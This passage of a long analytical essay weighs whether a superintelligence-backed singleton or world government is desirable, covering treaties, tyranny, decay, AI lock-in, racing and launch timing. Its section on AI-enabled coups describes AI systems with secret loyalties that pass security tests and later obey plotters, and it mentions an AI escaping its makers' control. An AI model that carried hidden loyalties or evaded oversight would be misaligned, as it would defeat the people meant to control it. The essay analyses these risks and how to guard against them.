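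This is a good reason to doubt that a singleton would be one giant mind, but a weaker reason to doubt that a singleton would form, because it could contain any number of minds that disagree.

### Agreement

Rivals could also create a singleton by treaty. Bostrom thinks this might happen almost immediately after the takeoff, because the powers would gain so much by avoiding war and agreeing on how to use space. They would need an enforcer strong enough to overrule any of them, which is the difficulty discussed in the previous section. But they might already be superintelligent, or have superintelligent help, which would make them much better than we are at designing an enforcer they could trust.

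The powers would also have to agree on shares, and Torges warns that rival ideas of fairness could prevent that. Bostrom accepts that hard bargaining could affect the terms, but sees no clear reason for it to delay an agreement for long if there is ever going to be one. He thinks the alternative is some form of fighting, which one coalition might win or which might go on indefinitely and leave no singleton. He seems to give too little weight here to the possibility that the powers live beside each other in an uneasy peace, as nuclear states have done since 1949.

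A treaty made before the takeoff could be a joint AI project. If most of the strongest countries joined, the project might have a good chance of finishing first, especially if any competitor had to stay small to remain secret. Bostrom notes that large scientific collaborations such as the Large Hadron Collider succeeded mainly because the partners wanted to share costs. Military technology is harder to share. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, saying that the Americans wouldn't even share their milking machines. During the Second World War the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but kept it secret from the Soviet Union, which was also an ally.

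If the parties sign a treaty before the takeoff, they will understand less about what they are agreeing to and have weaker tools for checking each other. If they wait until afterwards, they might have better tools, but one of them might no longer need an agreement.

### A world government nobody planned

Forethought describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become the world's government without intending to. AGI is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Someone has to decide whose instructions the system will follow when its written rules are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the system then improves itself into a superintelligence far ahead of any other, that board controls the most powerful system in the world.

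From then on, the board could hand the system to elected leaders or publish it for everyone to use, but nobody could force it to. Forethought speculates that such a project might quickly automate 99% of the economy and disarm other countries without bloodshed. The lead-time condition applies here too, since rivals who caught up within weeks could stop the project. The difference is that the project's founders might have designed the board to run a research programme without ever considering how it should govern eight billion people.

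How likely a superintelligence project is to become a world government depends partly on who owns it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own state has an army and can watch it, threaten it or take it over. A government project has no higher authority above it, but to get a copy of the system, other countries might threaten war or cut off the parts needed to make computer chips. A group of governments would be harder to resist, because it would have fewer opponents and might control the entire supply chain for chips. On Forethought's account, an international project could be a more effective route to world government, though it is often presented as the alternative to domination by one country.

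Forethought therefore thinks it would be better for several democratic governments to run the project, under an interim agreement that they must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. It holds these views only weakly, and it isn't arguing that such a project would be best all things considered. The end date would also need to be enforceable, because if the project had gained a decisive advantage by then, its members could decide not to renegotiate.

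### Who shares in the benefits

Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve several problems, including extreme inequality after a technological breakthrough. A singleton agreed on in advance could divide the benefits by rules that everyone accepted before knowing who would make the breakthrough, but one created by the winner of a race would share only as much as the winner wanted.

Suppose three powers are racing for 100 units of resources, and their chances of winning everything are 50%, 30% and 20%. Each values a share at its square root, so four times as many resources are worth only twice as much. Winning all 100 units is then worth 10, and a 50% chance of winning is worth 5, the same as a guaranteed 25 units. The second power would accept any guaranteed share above 9 units, and the third any share above 4. The three powers together need only 38 units to be as well off as racing would make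 them, and even the favourite would prefer equal thirds to racing.

That changes as the outcome becomes clearer. If the favourite's chance of winning rises above about 58%, it no longer prefers equal thirds. At 90% it wants at least 81 units, and once it has won it has no selfish reason to give up any. Agreement therefore remains possible until the race is nearly over, but the weaker powers' share shrinks as they wait.

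There is more than one galaxy for every living person, and Bostrom argues that most people would rather have one for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion. But he notes that people who care about being richer than everyone else won't be satisfied by any fixed amount, and that digital minds could use extra resources to live longer or think better, which would make greed more rational than it is now. The argument also fails for a utilitarian, who might think a billion galaxies full of happy people are a billion times better than one.

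He gives several reasons to expect broad projects to share more with outsiders too. With a larger membership, more outsiders have friends or relatives on the inside, and someone inside is more likely to want to benefit everyone. Sharing also requires a smaller sacrifice. If 90% of people already belong and own everything in equal shares, they can bring the rest up to their own level by giving up 10% of what they have, whereas they would have to give up 99% if only 1% belonged.

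Bostrom thinks fairness also supports sharing, because a project that builds superintelligence puts everybody at risk, including people who never agreed to it. This gives people outside the project a claim to benefits even if they contributed nothing. Having a claim doesn't guarantee that they will receive any benefits, and a small project run by an altruist could be more generous than a treaty among many selfish governments.

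Sharing power is harder than sharing wealth. Forethought warns that countries could easily exploit a system of one vote per person once they could create digital citizens. A country of five million whose population doubled every month would outnumber eight billion people in less than a year. With one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States. Forethought prefers to fix each country's votes according to its initial size, but acknowledges that this could become very unrepresentative as populations changed.

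## What could go wrong with a singleton

The fifth premise is that a singleton would do less harm than it prevented. Bostrom doesn't go that far, and the first disadvantage he lists is that the singleton might be a bad one. States turn bad too, but a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation.

Suppose the world has ten equal states, each with a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. On average, one person in ten ends up under a tyrant, the same as if a single government ruled everyone and had a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. But neighbours can help end a tyranny by invading it, overtaking it, taking in its refugees or passing on their inventions to it. East Germany lost about three million people to West Germany before it built the Berlin Wall, and most of those who stayed could see on West German television how their neighbours lived. If neighbours give a tyranny a 2% chance of ending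 each year, it lasts fifty years on average. If a tyranny without neighbours has a 0.1% chance, it lasts a thousand years on average, so the same initial risk produces twenty times as many years of tyranny.

Bostrom also expects some singletons to add layers of bureaucracy, and he doesn't say whether the waste would exceed the gains. If a singleton added one layer above the existing states, and that layer were as wasteful as each one in the earlier example of a large organisation, it would waste about a tenth of world output. The two armed powers in the section on war used a larger share, 24 units out of 100, to deter each other. The fifth premise therefore depends much more on how likely a singleton is to turn bad, and how long it would stay that way, than on bureaucratic waste.

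### A tyranny with no rivals

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan discusses governments that try to remake human nature, such as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao. He estimates that such governments killed over 100 million civilians, and argues that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. Their threats were credible only if they carried them out on a huge scale, and some victims could not have obeyed anyway, since aristocrats, for example, couldn't change the class they were born into. The harm a world dictator did would therefore depend heavily on the dictator's goals, and one who only wanted to stay in power might kill far fewer people than Stalin did.

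These regimes mostly did not last. Econlib (2005), an economics website, published extracts from the draft in which Caplan notes that Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. He thinks a totalitarian regime survives only if each leader hands over power to another believer. But a regime with freer rivals must expose its future leaders to the outside world to avoid falling dangerously far behind, and what they see there may make them stop believing. Alexander Yakovlev, a main architect of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, had spent ten years as the Soviet ambassador to Canada.

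A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its future leaders would have no freer country to visit. Caplan concludes that the main dangers are political movement towards world government and any technology that helps totalitarian regimes solve the problem of succession.

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admits this involves a lot of guesswork (Econlib, 2008). In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, and a rough calculation in another version of that profile puts it below 1%. Part of the gap arises because they are asking different questions. 80,000 Hours objects that most long-lasting tyrannies would not be perpetual, but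 Caplan's estimate only requires one to last a thousand years.

Neither figure fits the fifth premise without adjustment. Caplan's 5% covers futures with and without a world government, while the premise is about the chance of tyranny *given* a singleton. If a world government has a 25% chance of forming in that period, and his totalitarian order requires one, the chance of tyranny given a world government is 20%. But a thousand-year tyranny might not destroy most of the future's value, because Earth is likely to remain habitable for a million times as long. Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, counts a tyranny as an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. If people could still build a good future when it ended, Ord would call it a dark age.

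Caplan also suspects that fear of other disasters will lead people to tyranny. Fascists and communists both taught that the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could avert. He worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for a world government, which might be the greater threat. He thinks people underrate moderation and inaction, and notes that countries that did nothing special about poverty often grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. That is good evidence about economic policy, but it bears less on a weapon that a few people could build from cheap materials, because a government that did nothing might not have time to notice its mistake.

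A reader of the 2005 extracts replied that a planned world democracy would be safer than an accidental empire, partly because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to blame. Another reader pointed out that governments often ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. The second reader's argument seems stronger, because Stalin and Mao found most of their enemies at home, and a world government could do the same.

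Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in an essay for the Cato Institute that even if a world government stayed democratic, people harmed by its policies could not protect themselves by emigrating, or "vote with their feet." He also expects voters to understand a world government even less than they understand their own governments. People who move between countries, by contrast, can learn a good deal about both by living in them, and they benefit directly from choosing well.

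### Decay without competition

Caplan fears a regime that stagnates but survives, while Hanson asks whether such a regime would survive. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog, Hanson separates things that decay from things that renew themselves. Animals age, companies fail, empires fall, and legal systems and large computer programs become harder to change. Biospheres and industries open to newcomers keep going because new species and firms replace old ones. Heavily regulated industries behave more like the first group. Hanson's example is nuclear power, where strict regulation has greatly increased costs. He asks which group today's global governance belongs to.

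Programmers eventually abandon a program that has become too tangled to repair and start again, relying on other programs to do the same job in the meantime. A singleton has no substitute. A participant in *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online dialogue, argues that an organisation without rivals declines until it is barely competent enough to avoid destroying itself, and then collapses when two crises arrive together. If two kinds of crisis are independent and each strikes in one year out of twenty, both strike in the same year about once in 400 years. On this view, a singleton would not preserve tyranny for long, but its collapse might be worse than an ordinary empire's because no other state would be left to preserve knowledge. When the western half of the Roman Empire collapsed, the eastern half survived for another thousand years and kept much of its learning.

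If Hanson is right about decay, Caplan's thousand-year tyranny is less likely. But in *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson admits he missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. He thought of it while considering futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world government run this way might avoid collapse by tying policy to long-term measures of success, but it might also pursue a terrible goal very efficiently.

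In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that past governments were so weak that communities had to compete, and that this competition kept their cultures adapted to the world. Better governance would let communities with bad goals get worse faster and those with good goals improve faster. He expects this wider variation to help in the long run, because the better-adapted communities would win, although the transition could be painful. A singleton could also turn out anywhere in that wider range, but it would have no rivals, so competition could not select the better outcomes.

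"Adapted" here means able to survive and spread, not necessarily good. The section on competition among digital minds described how selection could remove music or even consciousness. A singleton that protected them from selection would appear to be decaying by Hanson's measure. His warning is most persuasive about ordinary competence, such as inspectors' ability to notice secret weapons after three centuries without an incident.

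### How AI could make a regime last

Much of the argument about decay relies on human institutions, whose members die and forget. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider institutions made of AI systems. They list causes of instability in past institutions, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values. They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

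Such an institution would need a record of its goals that never changed. Suppose it keeps 21 copies of every bit in different places, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, a program compares the copies and resets any that disagree with the majority. A given bit is recorded wrongly only if at least 11 of its copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸ in any year. For a file of a billion bits, the chance of any uncorrected error in a billion years is about one in three billion. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it does not cover a saboteur who changes all of them at once.

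An unchanging text still needs someone to interpret it. American judges have worked from the same Constitution for more than two centuries, with only 27 amendments, and still disagree about what it means. An AI regime could store an interpreter along with the text, such as a digital mind that knew exactly what the founders intended, and start a fresh copy whenever a new question came up. The same method would give it officials who never grew old or changed sides. But a fresh copy knows nothing about events since the founding, and a copy that learns about them might change its mind. The regime could test its experienced copies against fresh ones and retire any whose judgements differed too much, but it would have to decide whether each difference was drift or good sense.

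The people a singleton governs might be software too. 80,000 Hours points out that a regime could then reset the simulation to a moment before its leaders lost control, so a rebellion could succeed many times without any of the rebels remembering it. Better lie detectors would help a regime exclude officials who were not true believers. But new technology doesn't always favour the ruler, since mobile phones make it easier to organise against a government.

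All of this assumes that somebody can build AI systems that reliably have the goals their makers intended, and that the regime has already defeated its rivals. Durability would preserve a good singleton as well as a bad one, so it makes the singleton's initial character more important.

A calculation makes the fifth premise more precise. Suppose the best possible future scores 1 and a worthless one scores 0. A divided world would on average lose a share *d* of the value to war, waste and selection, while a permanent singleton would have a probability *p* of scoring 0 and would otherwise score 1. The singleton is better if *p* is less than *d*, so if *d* is 20%, it must have more than an 80% chance of turning out well. If a bad singleton would be full of suffering and score −1, the singleton's expected value would be 1 − 2*p*, and *p* would have to be below 10%. A singleton that could recover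 from its mistakes could be better even with a higher chance of going wrong at first, which is the main reason to care about its design.

### Seizing power with few helpers

A singleton could begin well and then fall into the wrong hands. Dictators have always depended on other people, who sometimes refuse to help. In August 1991, an attempted coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies.

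"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests and later obey someone other than their commanders. And a few senior officials could get exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

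AI systems could make plots much easier to keep secret. If a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is under 1%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 95%. Secret loyalties might also survive across generations of AI systems, because a disloyal system could pass its loyalty on to a successor it helped build. Such a loyalty might be much harder to find than the flaw in Åkesson's 66-line program, described in the section on treaties.

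A successful coup in a singleton would take over the whole world, whereas in a divided world it takes one country and the others can refuse to deal with the new ruler. A coup inside a state with a decisive lead over the others could also create a singleton that nobody outside the plot had agreed to. The people who run a leading AI project are therefore among those a cautious supporter of a singleton should worry about most.

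Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. These measures would fit a singleton made of many institutions fairly well, but would be much harder to apply to a singleton that was one machine.

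### Handing power to the machines

Some people would rather have a superintelligent AI in charge than any human, because it might be wiser and would have no need to enrich relatives. That idea caused a public argument in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. A few days earlier, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that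 losing all "agency and control and voice" in exchange for a cure for cancer was a terrible sales pitch.

Amodei called it absurd to attribute such a view to him. In a long post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions. He argued that even if the claim were true, people should not give up self-determination for better and faster decisions, and that the same applies to government by AI. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where his view of automation is mixed. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

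The leaders who spoke publicly all rejected a handover, and the only people reported to favour one were unnamed employees. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that not all of them thought it would be good.

A singleton could not be tested in repeated trials, and people might not be able to remove it if they disliked the results. Mills reports that supporters of a handover compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show machines drive more safely, people should drive less. The comparison is limited because cars make billions of journeys, so anyone can count the crashes, and a city that dislikes the results can ban them.

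Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful but leaves out the awkward case of a treaty bot strong enough to hold superpowers to a weapons ban. The bot's task would be narrow, but its makers would still have to decide whether they were delegating a job or appointing a ruler. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who worries that humans could lose control without making any such decision. He fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, although human officials might still hold all the offices.

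### Designs for a limited singleton

The obvious way to reduce these dangers is to give the singleton less to do, as with Bostrom's machine that enforces only a few background rules. How much such a machine would have to monitor depends on the problem people want it to solve.

| Problem | Possible rule | What the enforcer would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Arms races between powers | No weapons beyond an agreed limit | Weapons factories, military bases and large computing centres |
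| Race to colonise space | No departure without permission | Every large launch site |
| Cheap weapons of mass destruction | Nobody may make them | Laboratories, and perhaps homes |
| Selection against what people value | Limits on copying minds | Every computer able to run one |

The launch rule seems to take few resources to enforce and intrudes on hardly anyone. Enforcing the copying rule could require access to nearly every machine in the world, and to the citizens themselves if many were digital. A singleton limited to a few rules can therefore be quite unintrusive if people want it only to prevent war or a race for the stars, but much more intrusive if they want it to protect their values from competition. Its makers would also have to stop it from adding rules, either by building the limit into its goals or by restricting who can command it.

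Bostrom also suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. People could then emigrate from a badly run region, and its government could learn from better ones. This restores much of what Somin and Hanson fear losing, while the centre keeps the power to settle disputes. But it protects only against failures in the regions. If the centre turned bad, it could close the borders between regions or impose the same rules everywhere. Diversity also brings back some competition, so the centre would have to stop a region from, for example, filling the others with a billion copies of its most productive citizen.

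Divided control is meant to reduce the danger from the central power itself. Suppose five parties hold keys to the enforcer, and each has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt and a separate 10% chance of wrongly blocking something necessary.

| Keys needed to act | Chance that corrupt parties can act alone | Chance that necessary action fails |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler, one key | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
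| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a majority of keyholders to agree makes both abuse and failure to act about eleven times rarer. Requiring everyone's consent makes abuse almost impossible, but it leaves the enforcer unable to act two times in five, too often to stop an arms race. These figures assume that the keyholders fail independently. Five copies of the same AI would not, and five governments that bought their AI from one company might not either. A majority also needs time to meet, so in a fast-moving crisis the keyholders might leave the decision to the machine.

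An expiry date, like the one in Forethought's proposal for an interim project, could limit the damage from a bad choice. For centuries, the Romans appointed dictators for emergencies, normally for no more than six months, until Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life in 44 BC. Caesar could do this because nobody else was strong enough to hold him to the old limit, so a singleton's expiry date would need other keyholders able to enforce it.

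An expiry date could defeat the singleton's purpose. If everyone knows that the enforcer will shut down in twenty years and a decisive weapon takes five years to build, each power has reason to start building one secretly in year fifteen, or at least to be ready to start on the last day. It would be better for the leaders' mandate to expire while the ban on weapons continued. That would preserve enough power to stop an arms race, but it would also leave a working enforcer that anyone who wanted to keep control could seize.

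Finally, humanity could postpone irreversible choices. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes doing this through a "long reflection", a period safe from immediate catastrophe in which people would work out what they wanted. He estimates that each year's delay puts only about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range, so a thousand years would forfeit about one part in five million. The main difficulty is that less reflective groups would gain ground in the meantime unless somebody had the power to stop them. The reflection therefore requires a strong treaty or a temporary singleton, and whoever ran it could influence what people concluded. A regime with the mind-control technology that Bostrom mentions could dictate the conclusion.

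### Carlsmith's dilemma

These designs are least suited to Bostrom's fourth problem, evolution in directions nobody wants. Carlsmith's power maximisers, agents that want only to grow, would accept no limit on their growth, so someone would have to restrain them by force. Anyone able to do that would also be dangerous.

How much force this takes depends on how fast such agents grow. Suppose one group starts with a thousandth of everyone else's combined resources. If it gains on them by 10% a year, it catches up in about 72 years, which gives ordinary inspectors and courts plenty of time to notice. If it doubles its relative size every month, it catches up in ten months. The enforcer would then have to find it much earlier, when it might be a few programs on a rented computer. Searching every rented computer for such programs is the kind of surveillance that Caplan and Davidson et al. have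 reason to fear.

The enforcer would also need to tell a power maximiser from a patient group with good aims, and the two may behave the same way until one of them wins. It would therefore have to inspect what they want. If the agents are digital minds, that amounts to policing thoughts, and a ruler could call any opponent a power maximiser. Policing actions would be safer, for example by limiting how quickly anyone may take new territory. This limit would also bind people with good aims, but they could accept it if everyone else had to obey it. The limit would still need an enforcer stronger than any agent it restrained, and a power maximiser's best move would be to take control of that enforcer.

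## Whether extra risk during the takeoff is justified

Even if a singleton would prevent more harm than it caused, people would still have to decide how much danger to accept to get one. The sixth premise is that they should accept some. Bostrom raises the idea in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, while discussing whether to welcome faster computers. He writes that if a singleton matters enough for solving the coordination problems that follow the takeoff, it "might be worth accepting a greater risk" during the takeoff. He doesn't say how much risk, or claim that a singleton does matter that much.

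### Speed, safety and the lead

Faster computers bring superintelligence sooner, which leaves less time to solve what Bostrom calls the control problem, making a superintelligence do what its makers intend. They also let a project replace understanding with brute force. For example, a project could generate millions of programs and keep the best performer, but its developers may not know how it works.

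The takeoff may also be quicker when it comes. If hardware is already a thousand times better than necessary when someone finds the right software, the first human-level system could run as a thousand copies on its first day. Bostrom calls this spare capacity a hardware overhang.

A fast takeoff makes a singleton more likely but leaves people less time to respond. With spare hardware, an AI that escaped its makers' control would also need fewer machines to make itself superintelligent, and small projects, which may be less careful, could compete with large ones. Bostrom tentatively concludes against faster hardware, but says his verdict could change if the dangers from divided powers after the takeoff proved extremely large.

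A project that wants to rule alone has to make a similar choice about its own lead. If capabilities double every two weeks and the leader is 64 times as capable as its rival, a month's pause for testing lets the rival double about twice, which leaves the leader only 16 times as capable.

A singleton could also make a dangerous step safer, if it formed early enough. Bostrom imagines that emulated human brains arrive before other forms of advanced AI, and that one project is six months ahead. Emulations running 100,000 times faster than people could spend the equivalent of 50,000 years on the control problem before they had any competition. If the project used its lead to form a singleton, the emulations could take as long as they liked. The transition to AI would still lie ahead, however, and Bostrom finds it very unclear whether the total risk of the two transitions would be lower than the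 risk of going straight to AI. But any authority that controlled all the world's AI projects before superintelligence existed would have the same freedom to wait.

### How racing erodes precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. In their model, each of *n* teams has an ability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is large, the most able team usually wins. If µ is small, a less able team can win by taking fewer precautions.

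A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. The price is an extra disaster risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n*. A team has no reason to change its precautions when the gain equals the price, that is, when *se*/µ = 1/*n*. This gives

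*s* = µ/(*en*)

with full precautions if the result is above 1. Two teams with complete enmity and µ = 1 therefore take half of the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams it does so four times in five.

When µ is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
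| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More competitors and more enmity between them make disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, so does information about how capable the teams are. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut them too.

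The model bears on the sixth premise through enmity, *e*, which is high when people think the winner will rule everyone and that a rival's rule would be terrible. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Convincing the competitors that the takeoff will decide who governs the world forever could therefore make the takeoff more dangerous, even if the claim were true.

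In the model, if everyone knows that the leader's ability exceeds the next team's by Δ, the leader can take precautions of Δ/*e* without giving the next team a reason to overtake it. With Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, that is 0.6. The other team could overtake only by reducing its own precautions below 0.3, and would then score at most 0.3 on average. If it lets the leader win, it scores 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3. A leader with a big enough advantage in ability can therefore be both safe and dominant, but a project that gets ahead by skipping precautions has already given up the safety that its lead was supposed to allow.

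Real developers may differ from the teams in the model. Miles Brundage, commenting on the chapter in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that safety and capability trade off as neatly as the model assumes. Customers may prefer careful companies, and systems that work closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. He thought the model's main value was probably in testing assumptions. One reader replied that cases where incentives already favour safety need little attention, so it makes sense to concentrate on the others. That is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but it isn't a reason to treat the model's percentages as forecasts.

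### A break-even rule

A simple rule can illustrate how much risk a singleton might be worth. Bostrom does not propose this rule, and its numbers are invented.

Futures score from 0 to 1, as in the previous section. A fast route favours a singleton. With probability *a* it ends in catastrophe during the takeoff, and if it doesn't, there is a chance *b* that the singleton is worthless. A careful route has a takeoff risk of *x* and leaves several independent powers. There is a chance *f* that they fail to coordinate, and the failure destroys a share *l* of the future's value. The fast route is better only if

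(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) > (1 − *x*)(1 − *f* × *l*)

Suppose *x* is 10%, *f* is 30% and *l* is 60%. The careful route then scores 0.9 × 0.82, or 0.738. If *b* is 10%, the fast route is better as long as its takeoff risk is below 18%, so a singleton is worth up to eight percentage points of extra risk. If *b* is 20%, the limit falls to about 8%, which is below the careful route's 10%, so no extra risk is worth taking.

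Extra risk can be worthwhile only if *b* is smaller than *f* × *l*, which is the fifth premise in symbols. If it is smaller, the most extra risk worth accepting is

(1 − *x*)(*f* × *l* − *b*)/(1 − *b*)

This calculation assumes that the only alternative to a singleton is permanent division, which makes the fast route look better than it is. The powers might unite later, in one of the ways described in the section on how a singleton could form. If there is a 50% chance that they do so before losing anything, and a 10% chance that the resulting union is worthless, the careful route scores 0.9 × 0.86. With *b* still at 10%, the limit drops from 18% to 14%, so the extra risk worth taking falls by half, from 8 percentage points to 4.

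A fast route may also fail to produce a singleton. Suppose it raises the chance of one from 40% to 60%, the chance of a bad singleton is 10% in either case, and division lasts if no singleton forms. The limit on the fast route's risk is then about 11.7%, less than two points above the careful route's risk. Real policies, such as faster investment in chips, would probably change the odds by a similar amount and would rarely settle whether a singleton forms.

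### Risks that end and risks that continue

Bostrom distinguishes a "step risk", which a person faces once when moving from one situation to another, from a "state risk", which builds up as long as a situation lasts. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across twice as fast doesn't halve it. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet faces a state risk, which grows with every minute.

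The takeoff is mostly a step risk. War between independent powers is a state risk, because each century of division brings another chance of it. If that chance is 1% a century, and a war would destroy everything, civilisation has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 centuries. On the same assumptions, the risk of war would take about 20 centuries to add up to the 18% loss in the example above.

The case for extra risk therefore depends heavily on how long the division would last. If the powers were going to unite after two centuries anyway, and the later singleton were no more likely to be bad, avoiding those two centuries would justify less than two percentage points of extra takeoff risk. The danger might also decline as the powers got used to each other. If it started at 1% a century and halved every century, the total would be only about 2%. The case is strongest for someone who expects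 the danger to stay high and the division to last, or who expects the powers to do permanent damage within a few years of the takeoff.

State risks also affect when to begin the takeoff. If superintelligence would remove other dangers, such as engineered plagues, waiting for it prolongs them. Bostrom thinks these risks are currently low, so a ten-year delay would add little danger and could leave people much better prepared. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei questions this. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no civilisation spreading among them, so something must almost always prevent this. If it usually happens at a stage humanity hasn't reached yet, it probably isn't an AI that takes over and expands, because we would see that too. Other dangers might then be worse than Bostrom assumes. A reader replied that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop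 almost every civilisation, which suggests that the main obstacle is already behind us. An AI could also wipe out its makers without spreading to other stars, so the lack of visible civilisations doesn't rule out a disastrous takeoff.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs a steady background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would remove no more risk than another year of waiting adds. For illustration, suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work removes a twentieth of the remaining launch risk each year. When launch risk is 10%, waiting a year removes 0.5 percentage points, far more than the 0.1 points it adds. When launch risk has fallen to about 2%, waiting removes only 0.1 points, so it is time to launch. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per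 cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors should accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques may not always make the world safer, because they might use some of the improvement to launch earlier.

### Counting only the living

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses most of these choices from an "impersonal" perspective, which gives future people the same weight as living ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that much more risk is acceptable. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, and that if it succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a probability *p* of killing everyone then increases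 life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *p* below about 97%.

That figure compares launching now with never launching, and it falls sharply if people can wait while safety improves. In the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Starting from a risk of 20%, the formula gives:

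| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2 years 7 months | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1 year 3 months | 1% |

Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and needn't last long if the work is very fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress soon after the first system capable of full AGI exists, because researchers could then test the system itself. He therefore suggests a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months to a few years before using the system widely.

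These results give the sixth premise much less support than the 97% suggests. The gamble is attractive because living people will otherwise die of age and disease, not because of the danger from divided powers. People who expected to live 1,400 years would care about wars in that time, but much less about a slow loss of values over a million years. If future people count equally, the loss from delay nearly disappears. Ord estimates that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range. At that rate, cutting takeoff risk by one percentage point would be worth a wait of 50 million years, provided nothing else went wrong in the meantime.

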